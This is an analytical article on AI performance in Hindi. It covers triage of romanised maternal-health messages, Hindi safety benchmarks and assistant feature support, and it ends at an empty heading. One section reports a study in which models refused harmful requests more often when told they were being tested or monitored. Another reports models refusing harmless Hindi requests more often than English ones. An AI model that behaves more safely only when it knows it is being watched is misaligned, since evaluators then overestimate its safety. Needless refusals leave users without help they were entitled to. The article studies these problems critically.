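Samiksha paid people to write questions they were curious about. Someone who messages a health service usually has a symptom or a worry and types quickly, with no reason to write carefully. IDR's *Can AI chatbots fix India's healthcare gap* quotes a question sent to a reproductive health chatbot. It begins *Calcium ki dawai morning mein or iron ki dawai dophar mein* ("calcium medicine in the morning and iron medicine in the afternoon") and asks whether this could cause a problem. Here *or* is a spelling of the Hindi *aur* ("and"), so a model that read it as the English "or" would answer a different question.

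In *Script Gap*, Khullar and colleagues tested models on real messages to their partner, an Indian maternal health organisation whose trained staff answer pregnant women, mothers and other carers on WhatsApp. The researchers sampled single messages from about 133,000 conversations in English, Nepali and five Indian languages. In the first version of the paper, from December 2025, they tested nine models on 3,156 messages. In a revised version, they tested eight models on 3,153.

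### Five in six Hindi messages used Latin letters

The sample table in the first version shows how people typed.

| Language | Native script | Latin letters | Share in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 145 | 717 | 83% |
| Telugu | 140 | 383 | 73% |
| Punjabi | 128 | 227 | 64% |
| Kannada | 252 | 211 | 46% |
| Nepali | 125 | 87 | 41% |
| Marathi | 252 | 166 | 40% |

Devanagari alone can't explain why the Hindi share is so high, because Marathi and Nepali speakers use the same script and typed most of their messages in it.

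The 83% comes from one service, not the whole country, and the researchers balanced the sample by language and message length. They counted a message as native script if it contained even one Indian character. GPT-4o sorted the messages, and human checkers agreed with it on 97% of a sample of 200. Some of the 323 English messages, which the table leaves out, may also have come from Hindi speakers.

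Another Indian health chatbot, Myna Bolo, supports Hinglish because many of its users speak Hindi but don't type it in Devanagari, according to Emory University (2025). A study of the chatbot by Deva, Ramani and colleagues (2025) has a Hinglish title, *Kya family planning after marriage hoti hai?* ("Does family planning happen after marriage?"). A benchmark in clean Devanagari would resemble only about one in six of the Hindi messages in the *Script Gap* sample.

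### Three labels and one score

The models had to triage each message by urgency, labelling it "emergency", "non-emergency" or "insufficient information". *Baby ko goindice, Hogya* ("The baby has jaundice") is an emergency because jaundice in a newborn can need urgent treatment, whereas a question about diet is not. The prompt instructed models to choose "emergency" if they were unsure between that and "insufficient information".

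For the first version, three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-80B) read each message together with the reply from the organisation's staff, and their majority vote became the answer key. The researchers then tested the same three models and six others on the messages alone.

People with clinical training labelled 300 messages to check the three-model vote. The vote agreed with them on 86.8% of the messages they called emergencies and 96.8% of those they called non-urgent, but only 46.7% of those they called too vague to judge. The staff member's reply may have cleared up what the message left out, so a model that reasonably judged a message too vague could be marked wrong.

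Khullar and colleagues scored the models by weighted F1. For each label, F1 combines precision (the share of the model's uses of that label that are right) and recall (the share of the label's true cases that it finds):

2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores for the three labels, weighting each by its share of the messages. Suppose 60 of 100 messages are non-urgent, 30 are emergencies and 10 are too vague, and a model's F1 scores for these groups are 0.90, 0.70 and 0.40. Its weighted F1 is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.79. Most of this score comes from the non-urgent messages, so a model can score well while missing many emergencies.

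### Hindi lost less than other languages

With all the Indian languages and Nepali pooled, romanised messages scored roughly 5 to 12 points lower than messages in native script. The Hindi drops were smaller. These are the five strongest models in the first version:

| Model | Hindi in Devanagari | Hindi in Latin letters | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8 | 81.6 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o | 80.0 | 77.5 | 2.5 |
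| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.0 | 74.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-80B | 82.1 | 77.1 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.2 | 71.8 | 3.4 |

Only 145 messages were in Devanagari, so each score on them has a margin of error of about six or seven points, and no single drop is strong evidence. All five models did worse on romanised Hindi, but they were tested on the same messages, so their results aren't five independent pieces of evidence.

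The largest losses were in languages other than Hindi. For example, Qwen3-80B's score in Kannada fell from 83.7 to 57.3. Models were probably trained on far more romanised Hindi than romanised Kannada, though the study doesn't test this.

The models seemed to do better when a romanised message included English words. Across all the languages, the five models averaged 80.3 on romanised messages that mixed in words from another language, usually English, and 70.4 on those that didn't. People may mix in English more when they ask certain kinds of question, so the words themselves may not explain the whole difference. But the result fits the controlled experiments, in which adding English to Hindi did little harm.

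### Too vague to judge

Most of the extra mistakes on romanised messages were of one kind. For example, Claude understood that *Tika kb lgega isko* ("When will this one get the vaccine?") was a question about vaccination, but labelled it "insufficient information" because the message mentioned no symptoms. Claude correctly labelled a similar question in Devanagari, about when children should be vaccinated, as "non-emergency".

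The table shows average error rates from both versions of the paper.

| Mistake | Version | Native script (%) | Latin letters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling a non-urgent message too vague | First | 7.0 | 13.5 |
| Calling a non-urgent message too vague | Revised | about 13 | about 25 |
| Missing an emergency | First | 6.5 | 7.7 |
| Calling an emergency non-urgent | Revised | 21.2 | 15.3 |

The revised rates are much higher, so the labels, the prompt or the way of counting must have changed. In both versions, though, Latin letters roughly doubled the number of non-urgent messages that models classified as too vague. By the revised figures, if 100 women ask routine questions, about 13 of the questions are classified as too vague when written in native script, and about 25 when written in Latin letters. The 12 additional women might have to explain themselves again or wait for a member of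 staff.

Khullar and colleagues call the gap "a critical safety liability", but the averages for emergencies give that claim little support. In the revised version, models recognised almost the same share of emergencies in both scripts, and were less likely to call an emergency non-urgent when it was romanised. Since there are only three labels, about six more in every 100 romanised emergencies must have been labelled "insufficient information". That is still a mistake, but a service that responds by asking for more detail has a second chance to catch the emergency, whereas a woman whose emergency the model calls non-urgent may get no further questions.

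The averages are less reassuring for Hindi, where GPT-4o recognised 75.4% of the emergencies written in Devanagari and 70.1% of the romanised ones. Qwen3-80B's rate fell further, from 78.5% to 64.9%. The Devanagari percentages fit a total of 65 emergencies, so GPT-4o's drop could easily be chance, but Qwen3-80B's is harder to dismiss.

GPT-4o's average across the six languages barely changed because its recognition of emergencies rose from 50.0% to 61.2% in Kannada and from 38.6% to 52.4% in Marathi, offsetting falls in the other four. An organisation that serves mainly Hindi speakers would be wrong to rely on that average.

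### Are the letters to blame?

People who type in Latin letters may also ask different questions, or give less detail, than people who type in Devanagari. The vaccination questions above differ slightly, since "this one" refers to a child whose age isn't given, while "children" makes the other a question about the general schedule. Khullar and colleagues checked in two ways whether script itself causes mistakes.

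One check used 453 prompts from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations, each written in both native script and Latin letters. A language model judged whether the tested model had understood both versions. Among the 364 Hindi pairs that passed, weighted F1 was 76.5 in Devanagari and 74.5 in Latin letters. For Kannada, the score was 11.2 points lower in Latin letters than in native script, while for Punjabi it was slightly higher.

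One prompt comes from a person with stomach pain and a fever three days after colon surgery. The model understood the romanised Hindi and noted that the symptoms could mean an infection, but labelled the case "conditionally emergent" instead of the correct "emergent". Script can therefore affect a decision even when a model has understood the message. For Hindi, though, a two-point gap could be due to chance.

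The comparison leaves out the messages that models misread, which may be the more dangerous ones. In an example from the instructions for judging comprehension, a woman who is seven months pregnant writes in romanised Punjabi that she can't feel her baby moving. The model took this to be about a seven-month-old baby. Claude's explanations also suggest that it sometimes couldn't read the messages at all. The words "appears regional" came up 37 times in its explanations for wrong labels on romanised messages and only once for correct ones. The conclusion in the first version of the paper, that the problem lies in models' decisions rather than their understanding, seems too strong.

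The other check used the real messages. GPT-4o converted the romanised ones into native script or translated them into English, and two models triaged the results. The scores below are weighted F1 over all the languages.

| Text the model received | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Native script, as sent | 81.3 | 77.6 |
| Latin letters, as sent | 75.3 | 73.0 |
| Latin letters, translated into English | 77.5 | 76.0 |
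| Latin letters, converted to native script | 80.1 | 76.4 |

Converting the messages to Devanagari recovered 4.8 of the 6 points that GPT-4o had lost and about three quarters of Llama's loss. If people who used Latin letters had simply asked harder or vaguer questions, changing the script wouldn't have helped this much. But the experiment can't separate the effect of script from that of spelling. When GPT-4o converts *kb*, a short form of *kab* ("when"), into कब, it standardises the spelling as well as changing the script.

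Khullar and colleagues also measured how uncertain two open models were about each next piece of text. GPT-OSS-20B averaged 5.6 bits of uncertainty on romanised messages and 3.6 on native script. A higher number means the model spread its predictions over more possible continuations. But it averaged 4.9 on English messages, which models triaged well. This measure is therefore a poor guide to which messages a model will get wrong, and the conversion experiment is better evidence.

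### Sending uncertain messages through a second prompt

The revised version proposes a fix that doesn't require a new model. The model first triages each message with an ordinary prompt. If its answer is uncertain, the system tries a second prompt that takes account of the message's script. GPT-4o needed the second prompt for 24% of messages and Qwen3-80B for 16%.

The results for romanised Hindi also show why weighted F1 is a poor guide to safety.

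| Method | GPT-4o: weighted F1 | GPT-4o: emergencies found (%) | Qwen3-80B: weighted F1 | Qwen3-80B: emergencies found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 79.9 | 70.1 | 77.8 | 64.9 |
| Script-aware prompt for every message | 80.0 | 56.3 | 80.3 | 67.0 |
| Script-aware prompt for uncertain messages only | 85.0 | 73.7 | 81.3 | 69.6 |

When GPT-4o used the script-aware prompt for every message, its F1 score hardly changed, but it found almost 14 fewer of every 100 emergencies. A team tracking only F1 would have thought the change harmless. Using the prompt for only some messages improved both measures, and GPT-4o wrote about a quarter less text than when it used the prompt for all of them. It still missed 26% of emergencies in romanised Hindi messages, so this fix isn't enough to let the model triage alone.

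Ordinary changes to a prompt can matter as much as script. Khullar and colleagues tested four prompts with GPT-4o on 500 messages. Weighted F1 stayed between 0.756 and 0.767, but the share of emergencies found ranged from 48% when the prompt included a few worked examples to 61% when it included written rules and a list of danger signs.

### How the estimate reached two million

Khullar and colleagues estimate that the script gap could cause nearly 2 million extra errors at their partner organisation alone. The calculation is

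41 million people × 56% using Latin letters × 8.5% = 1.95 million.

The 41 million are the patients and carers the organisation's programmes have reached since 2014. Many may never send a message, while others may send dozens. The 56% is the share of romanised messages in a sample that the researchers deliberately balanced by language, so it may not match the share among the organisation's actual users. The 8.5% is the average drop in F1, not an error rate.

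That last substitution matters little here. In the revised version, GPT-4o mislabelled 25.7% of native-script messages and 32.4% of romanised ones, a gap of 6.7 points. Claude's gap was about 8 points. The choice of language matters more. With the first version's average Hindi drop of 3.8 points, the same calculation gives fewer than 900,000 errors.

The figure of two million extra errors is a projection. It assumes that a model would sort one message from every person with no human check, whereas the organisation's own staff answer the messages. Many of the errors would also be routine questions that the model classified as too vague. The figure is best read as a warning about how many errors could occur if many services adopt such models without testing them on romanised text.

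### Older tests of Hindi health questions

Earlier studies found much larger problems in Hindi, but with models that are now obsolete. For *Better to Ask in English* (2023), Jin, Chandra and colleagues translated English health questions into Hindi, Spanish and Chinese and put them to GPT-3.5. On one set of 1,134 questions, its answers contradicted the experts' 3 times in English and 47 times in Hindi. They were less complete or less suitable than the experts' 98 times in English and 402 times in Hindi.

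GPT-3.5 also graded the answers. The researchers found only one medical expert to check a sample of the Hindi labels, and that expert agreed with about 84% of them. The rise from 3 to 47 is too large for grading mistakes alone to explain, but 47 is still only about 4% of the questions. Incomplete answers were a much more common problem.

*HEALTH-PARIKSHA* (Gumma, Raghunath and Sitaram, 2024) tested 24 models on 749 real questions from cataract patients and their families at a city hospital, giving every model the same hospital documents to answer from. GPT-4o graded the answers and generally rated them less accurate when the questions were in Indian languages than when they were in English. Only 19 of the questions were in Hindi, which is too few to compare models. The dataset also includes only questions that GPT-4 had already answered to a doctor's satisfaction, which excludes harder questions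 that might have shown larger differences.

The individual mistakes are more useful than the scores. Models answered well when asked *Agar operation ke baad pain ho raha hai, to kya karna hai?* ("If there is pain after the operation, what should I do?"). They answered badly when an English sentence contained the less common Hindi word *karwat*, which means turning onto one's side in bed. When asked how soon a patient could do this, one model answered that the patient could start cooking after a week. Another patient asked about "saving" after surgery, meaning shaving, and a model's answer was that the patient "should not be saved for more than 15 days".

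### Newer systems and newer models

*Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested a system built around GPT-4 Turbo for a WhatsApp service in India. Experts wrote 150 patient profiles, which the researchers turned into messages. The system directed the patient to care in 78 of the 90 urgent cases, including 95.6% of those needing immediate help and 77.8% of those needing care the same day. It raised a false alarm in 9 of the 60 other cases.

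The researchers then used 781 real questions in English, Hindi and Assamese. Experts reviewed the 17 that the system answered with a fixed reply. They approved all four emergency referrals, but found that the system had refused to answer a vague message about pain that could have been a crisis. The paper reports no false negatives for emergency referrals, which seems inconsistent with that refusal. The review didn't cover the other 764 questions, so it couldn't have found any emergencies the system missed there.

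The fixed replies were in English, so a woman who described heavy bleeding in Hindi could get the correct referral but be unable to read it. A triage score would still count that as a success. Gemini Pro, which graded the full replies, gave slightly worse marks for matching the user's language after the researchers added triage. Jha and colleagues blame the English templates and want versions in other languages. But changing 17 replies from the best mark to the worst could explain only about half of the decline, so other replies may also have been in the wrong language. The paper doesn't report separate scores for Hindi.

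The strongest models of 2026 show small performance gaps between many languages other than Hindi. *HealMed* (2026) uses translated questions that medical experts checked in eight languages. On multiple-choice questions and tests of medical inference, the five commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored between 1.9 and 5.5 points lower on average in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in six languages with more training data. The test didn't include Hindi, but Hindi has far more text online than Zulu, so the gap for formal Hindi is probably small too. The test also has no romanised or misspelled messages, and there don't seem to be published results for these models on romanised Hindi triage.

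Using existing English tests to fill that gap risks marking down answers that suit India. In *Beyond the Rubric*, Dey, S and colleagues (2025) gave the chatbot Myna Bolo 330 HealthBench questions in English. The automatic grader gave its answers low scores, but two reviewers who are native Hindi speakers found many of them accurate and suitable for India. When asked which fish are safe in pregnancy, the chatbot recommended Indian fish such as rohu and katla, and lost points for leaving out fish sold mainly in the United States. Khullar and colleagues mostly avoid this problem because they took only prompts from HealthBench and judged urgency, not local advice.

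### What a single message leaves out

At one health service, 83% of Hindi messages were in Latin letters, and people wrote *goindice* for "jaundice" and *kb* for *kab*. Constructed tests could not have shown this, and the indexes of mixing used in controlled experiments don't count such spellings.

The *Script Gap* sample comes from one maternal health service, and a bank or a school would receive different questions. The language can differ too, as the cataract patients wrote mostly in English. Choosing an urgency label is also only a small part of helping someone. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) reports that, according to civil society groups, community health workers tend to want short answers, while patients and carers prefer longer, more reassuring ones. Correct urgency labels don't show whether a model's replies would suit either group.

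The test also leaves out information a real service would have. One woman asked *8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye* ("What should I do and avoid in the 8th month?"), and GPT-4o called the message too vague. Khullar and colleagues count this as a mistake because she was asking for general advice. On its own, though, the message could be about the eighth month of pregnancy or an eight-month-old baby. The service studied by Jha and colleagues sends users advice for each week of pregnancy, so it would often know which she meant. When it didn't, it could ask her, but a test of single messages can't show whether she would reply.

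## Safety tests run in Hindi

Urgency labels measure whether a model notices that a user is in danger, whereas most safety tests measure whether it will help a user harm someone else. A good test also checks that the model answers ordinary questions and treats different groups of people alike, as in these invented examples.

| Message to the assistant | Safe reply | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A request for a fake bank message that will trick people into paying | Refuse | Write the message |
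| *Aadhaar ko bank khate se kaise jodein?* ("How do I link my Aadhaar to my bank account?") | Explain the steps | Refuse |
| "A Brahmin and a Dalit applied for the same loan. Which one lied on the form?" | Say that nothing in the question shows who lied | Pick either one |

Aadhaar is an Indian government identity number linked to a person's fingerprints and other biometric data. Brahmins are traditionally at the top of the caste system, which treated Dalits as "untouchable". A model could get the first row right by refusing every request, so its refusal rate on harmful requests means little without its refusal rate on harmless ones.

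Good safety results in English may not carry over to Hindi, partly because developers do most of their safety training in English. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) warns that the effects of this training can weaken in other languages, particularly those with little training data, and in prompts that mix languages. Hinglish prompts are one example. Automatic graders can also misread Hindi replies.

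### Harms that an English list leaves out

BBQ, a widely used English test of bias, covers nine social categories drawn from American life, including race, religion and age. Caste is not among them, so even a perfect Hindi translation would not test for caste bias. Writing an Indian version also requires knowing how caste appears in a sentence. A surname or a family trade can reveal it, so a question can invite a caste stereotype without mentioning caste.

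This bias can also appear in Hindi grammar. A model might use the respectful *aayenge* ("will come") for an applicant with a Brahmin surname and the plain *aayega* for one with a Dalit surname, a difference that an English translation would hide.

Fraud also takes local forms. Indians make more than 20 billion payments a month through UPI, a system for sending money by phone, and criminals often try to get people's one-time passwords. In Shaastra's *Marking benchmarks* (2026), Mohammed Safi Ur Rahman Khan, a researcher at AI4Bharat, asks whether models built in Western societies would recognise these password scams or flag suspicious requests for Aadhaar details.

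A refusal test can't show whether an assistant handles a question about fraud well, because the person writing may be the victim. Someone might ask *Bank se phone aaya hai, OTP maang rahe hain. De doon?* ("The bank has phoned and they're asking for the OTP. Should I give it to them?"). A refusal would leave her without help while the caller waits. She needs a clear warning not to share the OTP, in words she can follow.

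### Perfect scores from five requests

*Inspect India Evals*, which India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published in July 2026, covers both caste and digital fraud. The ministry tested five open models on the six modules and gave the scores as percentages.

| What the module tests | Sarvam-M 24B | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 2.5 32B | DeepSeek-R1 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
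| Refusing harmful requests | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Handling requests about Aadhaar, UPI and similar services | 100 | 100 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Resisting pressure over three turns | 80 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Avoiding Indian social stereotypes | 60 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Knowledge of India | 60 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Translated academic questions | 46.2 | 32.5 | 30.0 | 80.6 | 26.2 |

Except for the academic questions, each score is based on only five items. A model that helped with a third of all harmful requests would refuse five in a row about 13% of the time ((2/3)⁵). The harmful requests exist in five languages, including Hindi, so if the five items covered all of them, each model was tested on just one in Hindi. The perfect scores therefore provide almost no evidence about safety in Hindi.

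The contrast between refusals and bias is somewhat stronger. Together, the models refused all 25 harmful requests but answered only 15 of 25 questions about stereotypes correctly. That gap would be very unlikely by chance if the answers were independent. But the models presumably all got the same five questions, so one or two hard ones could account for much of the gap. The paper doesn't say whether any of the five concerned caste.

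The average score for knowledge of India was just 28%. Sarvam-M's score of 60% is as uncertain as the others, so comparing it with results on IndQA isn't very informative.

The module on Aadhaar and UPI sensibly includes both requests that a model should refuse and ordinary questions that it should answer, but the paper combines the results into one score. DeepSeek-R1's 20% could mean that it helped with fraud, turned away honest users, or did some of each. The difference between its score and the two perfect scores is the only statistically significant one in the paper (p = 0.048), but that test compared the best and worst of five models after the results were in.

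The paper's "India Fairness Index" averages a model's scores on harmful requests, Aadhaar and UPI, stereotypes, and academic questions. DeepSeek-R1 scored 65.2 and Qwen 57.5, although Qwen did better on Aadhaar and UPI. DeepSeek-R1's lead comes from its academic score, so a model can get a higher fairness score by knowing more about subjects such as chemistry.

### One prompt in twelve languages

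*IndicSafe* is much larger, with 500 prompts that researchers at Oracle wrote in English about South Asian subjects such as caste, religion and health rumours. A quarter were harmless. Native speakers translated the prompts into 12 languages, and reviewers replaced four of the 100 Hindi translations they checked. The translators had instructions to use a formal or neutral style unless the context required otherwise. The models received prompts only in native scripts, so the test doesn't cover romanised Hindi.

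GPT-4o labelled 60,000 replies from ten models. Hindi had one of the higher shares of safe replies and relatively few ambiguous ones. GPT-4o's labels agreed with human labels most closely in Hindi (kappa 0.69). But the paper gives no safe rate for English, so it can't show whether the models were less safe in Hindi than in English.

Qwen 1.5 7B, a small and now old model, refused 42 of the 125 harmless Hindi prompts (33.6%), its worst result in any of the 12 languages. The paper's example of a harmless prompt is a question about the capital of Kerala.

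In the paper's best-known result, a model's 12 replies to a prompt all received the same label only 12.8% of the time. The abstract describes this as different judgements "in nearly 90% of cases when the language changes". That is misleading, because one differing label among the 12 counts as disagreement. If each label had an independent 85% chance of matching the usual one, all 12 would match for only 14% of prompts (0.85¹²).

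The grader's mistakes lower the figure further. In a sample of 400 replies, the researchers found that GPT-4o had wrongly labelled 48 (12%) as safe or unsafe. At that rate, if the errors were independent, even a model that behaved identically in every language would get 12 correct labels for only about 22% of prompts (0.88¹²).

The labels also overlap. The researchers told GPT-4o to count an "appropriate refusal" as safe but also gave it a separate label for refusals. If a model declined the same request in Hindi and Tamil, one reply could be labelled "safe" and the other "refusal". Factual errors count as unsafe, so poor knowledge of a language can look like a safety problem. The researchers also cut replies off at 200 tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Indian scripts often need more tokens than English for the same content, so some replies may have seemed ambiguous because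 they were incomplete.

The paper's consistency scores for individual models are less dramatic but more useful. They range from 58.0% for Mistral 7B to 84.8% for Grok-3, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 77.1% and GPT-4o mini at 74.5%. A company could use them to choose a model for a service in several Indian languages, but they don't show how often a model's Hindi replies differ from its English ones.

### Telling a model that it is being tested

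If a model is more careful when it recognises a test, its safety score will overstate how carefully it treats ordinary users. In October 2026, Garg and colleagues studied this in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. They gave four open models (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B, Qwen2.5 72B and Sarvam-M) 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in each language. Each request appeared with five different openings, four of which mentioned monitoring or testing.

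The table shows the average percentage of requests that the four models refused.

| Note before the request | Harmful, English | Harmful, Hindi | Harmless, English | Harmless, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 78.9 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| The company logs replies to improve its product | 80.5 | 81.3 | 1.9 | 5.5 |
| A safety team reviews the logged replies | 83.5 | 83.9 | 2.1 | 6.5 |
| A software-style tag marks a safety test | 85.3 | 85.8 | 2.0 | 8.1 |
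| A plain statement says this is a scored safety test | 88.3 | 90.1 | 2.8 | 8.4 |

Telling the models plainly that they were being tested raised refusals of harmful requests by about 11 points in both languages. In Hindi, the share of harmful requests the models complied with fell from about 21% to 10%, so a tester who announced the test would see fewer than half as many failures as one who didn't. Garg and colleagues report an average rise of 14.4 points across the five Indian languages, which is more than the rise in Hindi.

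With no note, the models refused harmful requests about as often in Hindi as in English. The gap was clearer for harmless requests, which all four models refused more often in Hindi. A harmless request was more than twice as likely to be refused in Hindi as in English, and the plain statement roughly doubled the Hindi rate. Some of these refusals may be misunderstandings, because the harmless Hindi requests were machine translations and the grader counted any reply without substantive help as a refusal.

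The study tells models about the test, so it doesn't show how often they would detect one themselves. The plain statement also includes a warning that unsafe replies will count as failures, which is close to an instruction to refuse. Comparing the two notes about logging is fairer because they differ only in the reason for keeping the replies. Mentioning a safety team raised refusals of harmful requests by 4.6 points across all six languages but by only 2.6 in Hindi, where the change wasn't statistically significant for any single model.

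Qwen2.5 72B replied in a language other than Hindi to 10.2% of the harmful Hindi requests, a higher rate than for any other language in the study.

### Joint tests by governments

Government institutes from several countries have run joint safety tests in languages other than English. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes one that gave two open models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The ten languages included Telugu but not Hindi. Safety in the languages other than English stayed within about 10–15% of the English level.

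The next exercise added Hindi and tested AI agents, which use software tools such as email to complete tasks (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). In each language, the researchers gave two unnamed models 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of private information. Most tasks came from English datasets, but the Hindi translators replaced some international bank account numbers with UPI details.

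The agents passed about 37% of the tasks in Hindi and 40% in English. That gap is about nine tasks out of 312, and each model did each task only once, so it could easily be chance. The low scores in both languages are more worrying, although an agent could fail a harmless task because it used a tool incorrectly. On openly malicious tasks, which an agent could pass only by refusing outright, the two models passed 41% and 31% in Hindi. The models Garg and colleagues tested refused far more often in conversation. The models and requests were different, but a company shouldn't assume that a chatbot's refusals will carry over once it can use tools.

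The weaker model replied in Hindi on only 71.1% of the Hindi tasks, even though its developer lists Hindi as a supported language. Native speakers also found the agents' tone very formal.

Two other models graded the agents' work as pass or fail. In Hindi, the better grader's verdicts differed from human verdicts on 27% of fraud tasks and 25% of privacy tasks. The other grader's verdicts differed on 44% and 52%, about what random guessing would produce. Both graders tended to be more lenient than people, so a company that relied on them could think its Hindi agent was safer than it is.

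Singapore's institute did the Hindi work, and the report doesn't list India as a participant. In March 2026, New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, described the India AI Safety Institute as a network connecting universities, companies and public bodies. Yet in October, Hindustan Times published an opinion article titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026). The disagreement may be about whether a network is enough. The India AI Safety Institute doesn't seem to have published any safety results for Hindi.

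The declaration from India's AI summit in February 2026 encouraged companies to join multilingual testing voluntarily, according to ISAS (2026), a research institute in Singapore. In August, AI4Bharat and Josh Talks AI launched Voice of India, a testing platform whose areas include safety and cultural appropriateness, according to Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026).

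New tests would be most useful if they covered the way people type. None of the Hindi safety studies described here gives a separate result for romanised Hindi or Hinglish. A test could give a model a harmful request, a similar harmless one and a scam victim's question, each written in Devanagari, romanised Hindi and Hinglish. Hindi speakers could then check whether each reply was safe and whether the victim would understand the warning.

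## Which assistant features work in Hindi, and how speech and cost are measured

Tests that send text straight to a model leave out the rest of the product. Some features, such as summarising an email, may not work in Hindi even if the model writes Hindi well. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came first on Artificial Analysis' Hindi index, but Google doesn't list Hindi among the supported languages for drafting emails with Gemini in Gmail.

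The table shows which functions have documented support in each language. It does not cover Alexa, Meta AI or Claude.

| Product and function | English | Hindi | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: menus and settings | Yes | Yes | Undated |
| ChatGPT: spoken conversation | Yes | Yes, with two Hindi voices | November 2026 |
| ChatGPT: spoken requests to use other apps or a browser | Yes | Not stated | November 2026 |
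| Gemini: spoken conversation (Gemini Live) | Yes | Yes | October 2024 |
| Gemini: email drafts and meeting notes | Yes | Not listed | June 2026 |
| Gemini: questions about your own emails and files | Yes | Not listed | June 2026 |
| Gemini: voiceovers for videos | Yes | Yes | June 2026 |
| Siri: spoken commands to a phone | Yes | Yes | 2024 |
| Apple Intelligence: rewriting and summarising text | Yes | No | September 2025 |

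"Not listed" means Google lists other languages for the function but not Hindi. "Not stated" means OpenAI describes the function without giving its languages.

### Official support and what works anyway

In June 2026, Google listed eight languages for drafting emails and taking notes in meetings, and 29 for the Gemini side panel, which answers questions about a person's own emails and files. Hindi was on neither list, and Google named it only for voiceovers. The 29 side panel languages included Danish, Norwegian and Catalan, which all have far fewer speakers than Hindi.

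A feature can still respond in Hindi without official support. Someone who types a Hindi request into the Gmail side panel may well get a good answer, because Gemini writes Hindi elsewhere, but Google hasn't promised that this will work. Some Hindi users may not get the chance to try. Google tells people to set their account language to English if they want the features it supports only in English, so someone who uses Google in Hindi would have to give up Hindi menus.

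A language setting can also affect some features of an app and not others. According to Google's *Change Gemini's language*, the setting controls Gemini's menus and affects which languages people can use when they say "Hey Google" or tap the microphone in the prompt box. Whatever the setting, Gemini can reply in any supported language to typed messages and in Gemini Live. Someone could therefore have a conversation in Hindi in Gemini Live but be misunderstood when making a Hindi request through the microphone button on the same phone.

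ChatGPT's menus are available in Hindi, according to OpenAI's *How to change your language setting in ChatGPT*. OpenAI was building Hindi voices in October 2026, and they seem to have been released by November, when its *ChatGPT Voice* listed two, Leher and Neer. Users can ask aloud for ChatGPT to create a document or work in a browser, if their plan allows it. If an action needs approval, they have to give it on the screen because ChatGPT doesn't accept it by voice. This precaution is sensible, but it is a barrier for people who use voice because they find reading difficult.

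OpenAI says its models are optimised for English but can work in many languages. The website where developers manage their use of the models is only in English.

### How long Hindi speakers waited

Gemini Live opened in English to paying subscribers in August 2024 and to all Android users in September, according to Digital Trends. Hindi followed in the next group of languages. Beebom's *Gemini Live Now Available in Hindi and 8 More Indian Languages* (2024) is dated 3 October, so Hindi arrived at most about two months after the first English release. According to Google's *New in Gemini*, people could use two languages on the same device, which suits those who speak both Hindi and English.

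Apple has taken longer. Siri launched in English in 2011 but began replying in Hindi only in 2024, with iOS 18, according to Smartprix's *Apple Siri will now Interact with You in Hindi*. Before that, it could understand Hinglish but not converse in it.

Apple Intelligence, a newer set of tools for tasks such as rewriting text, launched in October 2024 in US English only, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26.1 brings Apple Intelligence to these eight new languages*. Apple (2025) announced its arrival in India the following March. Indian English was among the languages planned for that year, according to Republic World's *Apple Intelligence to get support for Indian English, French, Vietnamese and more*. In September 2025, the owner of a new iPhone 17 complained on Apple's forum in a post titled *Apple Intelligence, not good because it does not support Hindi* (2025). Apple has since released a new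 generation of the tools with iOS 27, so the last row of the table may be out of date.

### Counting the wrong words

Someone who asks about a loan aloud needs the assistant to recognise her words. Developers usually measure speech recognition by word error rate, which compares the software's transcript with one that people have checked:

(words replaced + words left out + words added) ÷ words in the checked transcript.

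The formula works badly when a word has more than one correct spelling. *Building Voice of India* (2026), by Josh Talks, an Indian media company that also collects speech data, uses the sentence वह doctor के पास गया ("He went to the doctor"). The person who checked it left *doctor* in Latin letters. The first transcript below is the company's example, and the second is invented.

| Software's transcript | Difference | Word error rate | Meaning |
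|---|---|---|---|
| वह डॉक्टर के पास गया | *doctor* is in Devanagari | 1 ÷ 5 = 20% | He went to the doctor |
| वह doctor के पास नहीं गया | Adds *nahin* ("not") | 1 ÷ 5 = 20% | He did not go to the doctor |

A correct transcript gets the same score as one that reverses the meaning. The formula also counts numbers written as digits as errors. For example, writing *paanch sau* ("five hundred") as 500 counts as one word replaced and one left out.

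AI4Bharat and Josh Talks built a speech test, Voice of India, that accepts many spellings of each word. For the name Amitabh Bachchan, it allows six spellings of the first word and eight of the second, or 48 combinations. Josh Talks estimates that accepting such variants lowers error rates by roughly two to six percentage points.

Josh Talks credits the lists of variants to native-speaking linguists, but *Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger role for software. Gemini 3 Flash proposed the variants and removed bad ones, and people reviewed some of the disputed cases. Gemini 3 Flash is also one of the systems tested, so the lists could favour its spellings, although it didn't come first.

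Accepting some variants also removes real distinctions. In one published Hindi example, the test accepts है (*hai*) in place of हैं (*hain*). This does little harm there because the sentence is about a group of people. In a sentence about one person, the same swap could turn a respectful verb into a plain one without adding to the error rate.

### What Voice of India found in Hindi

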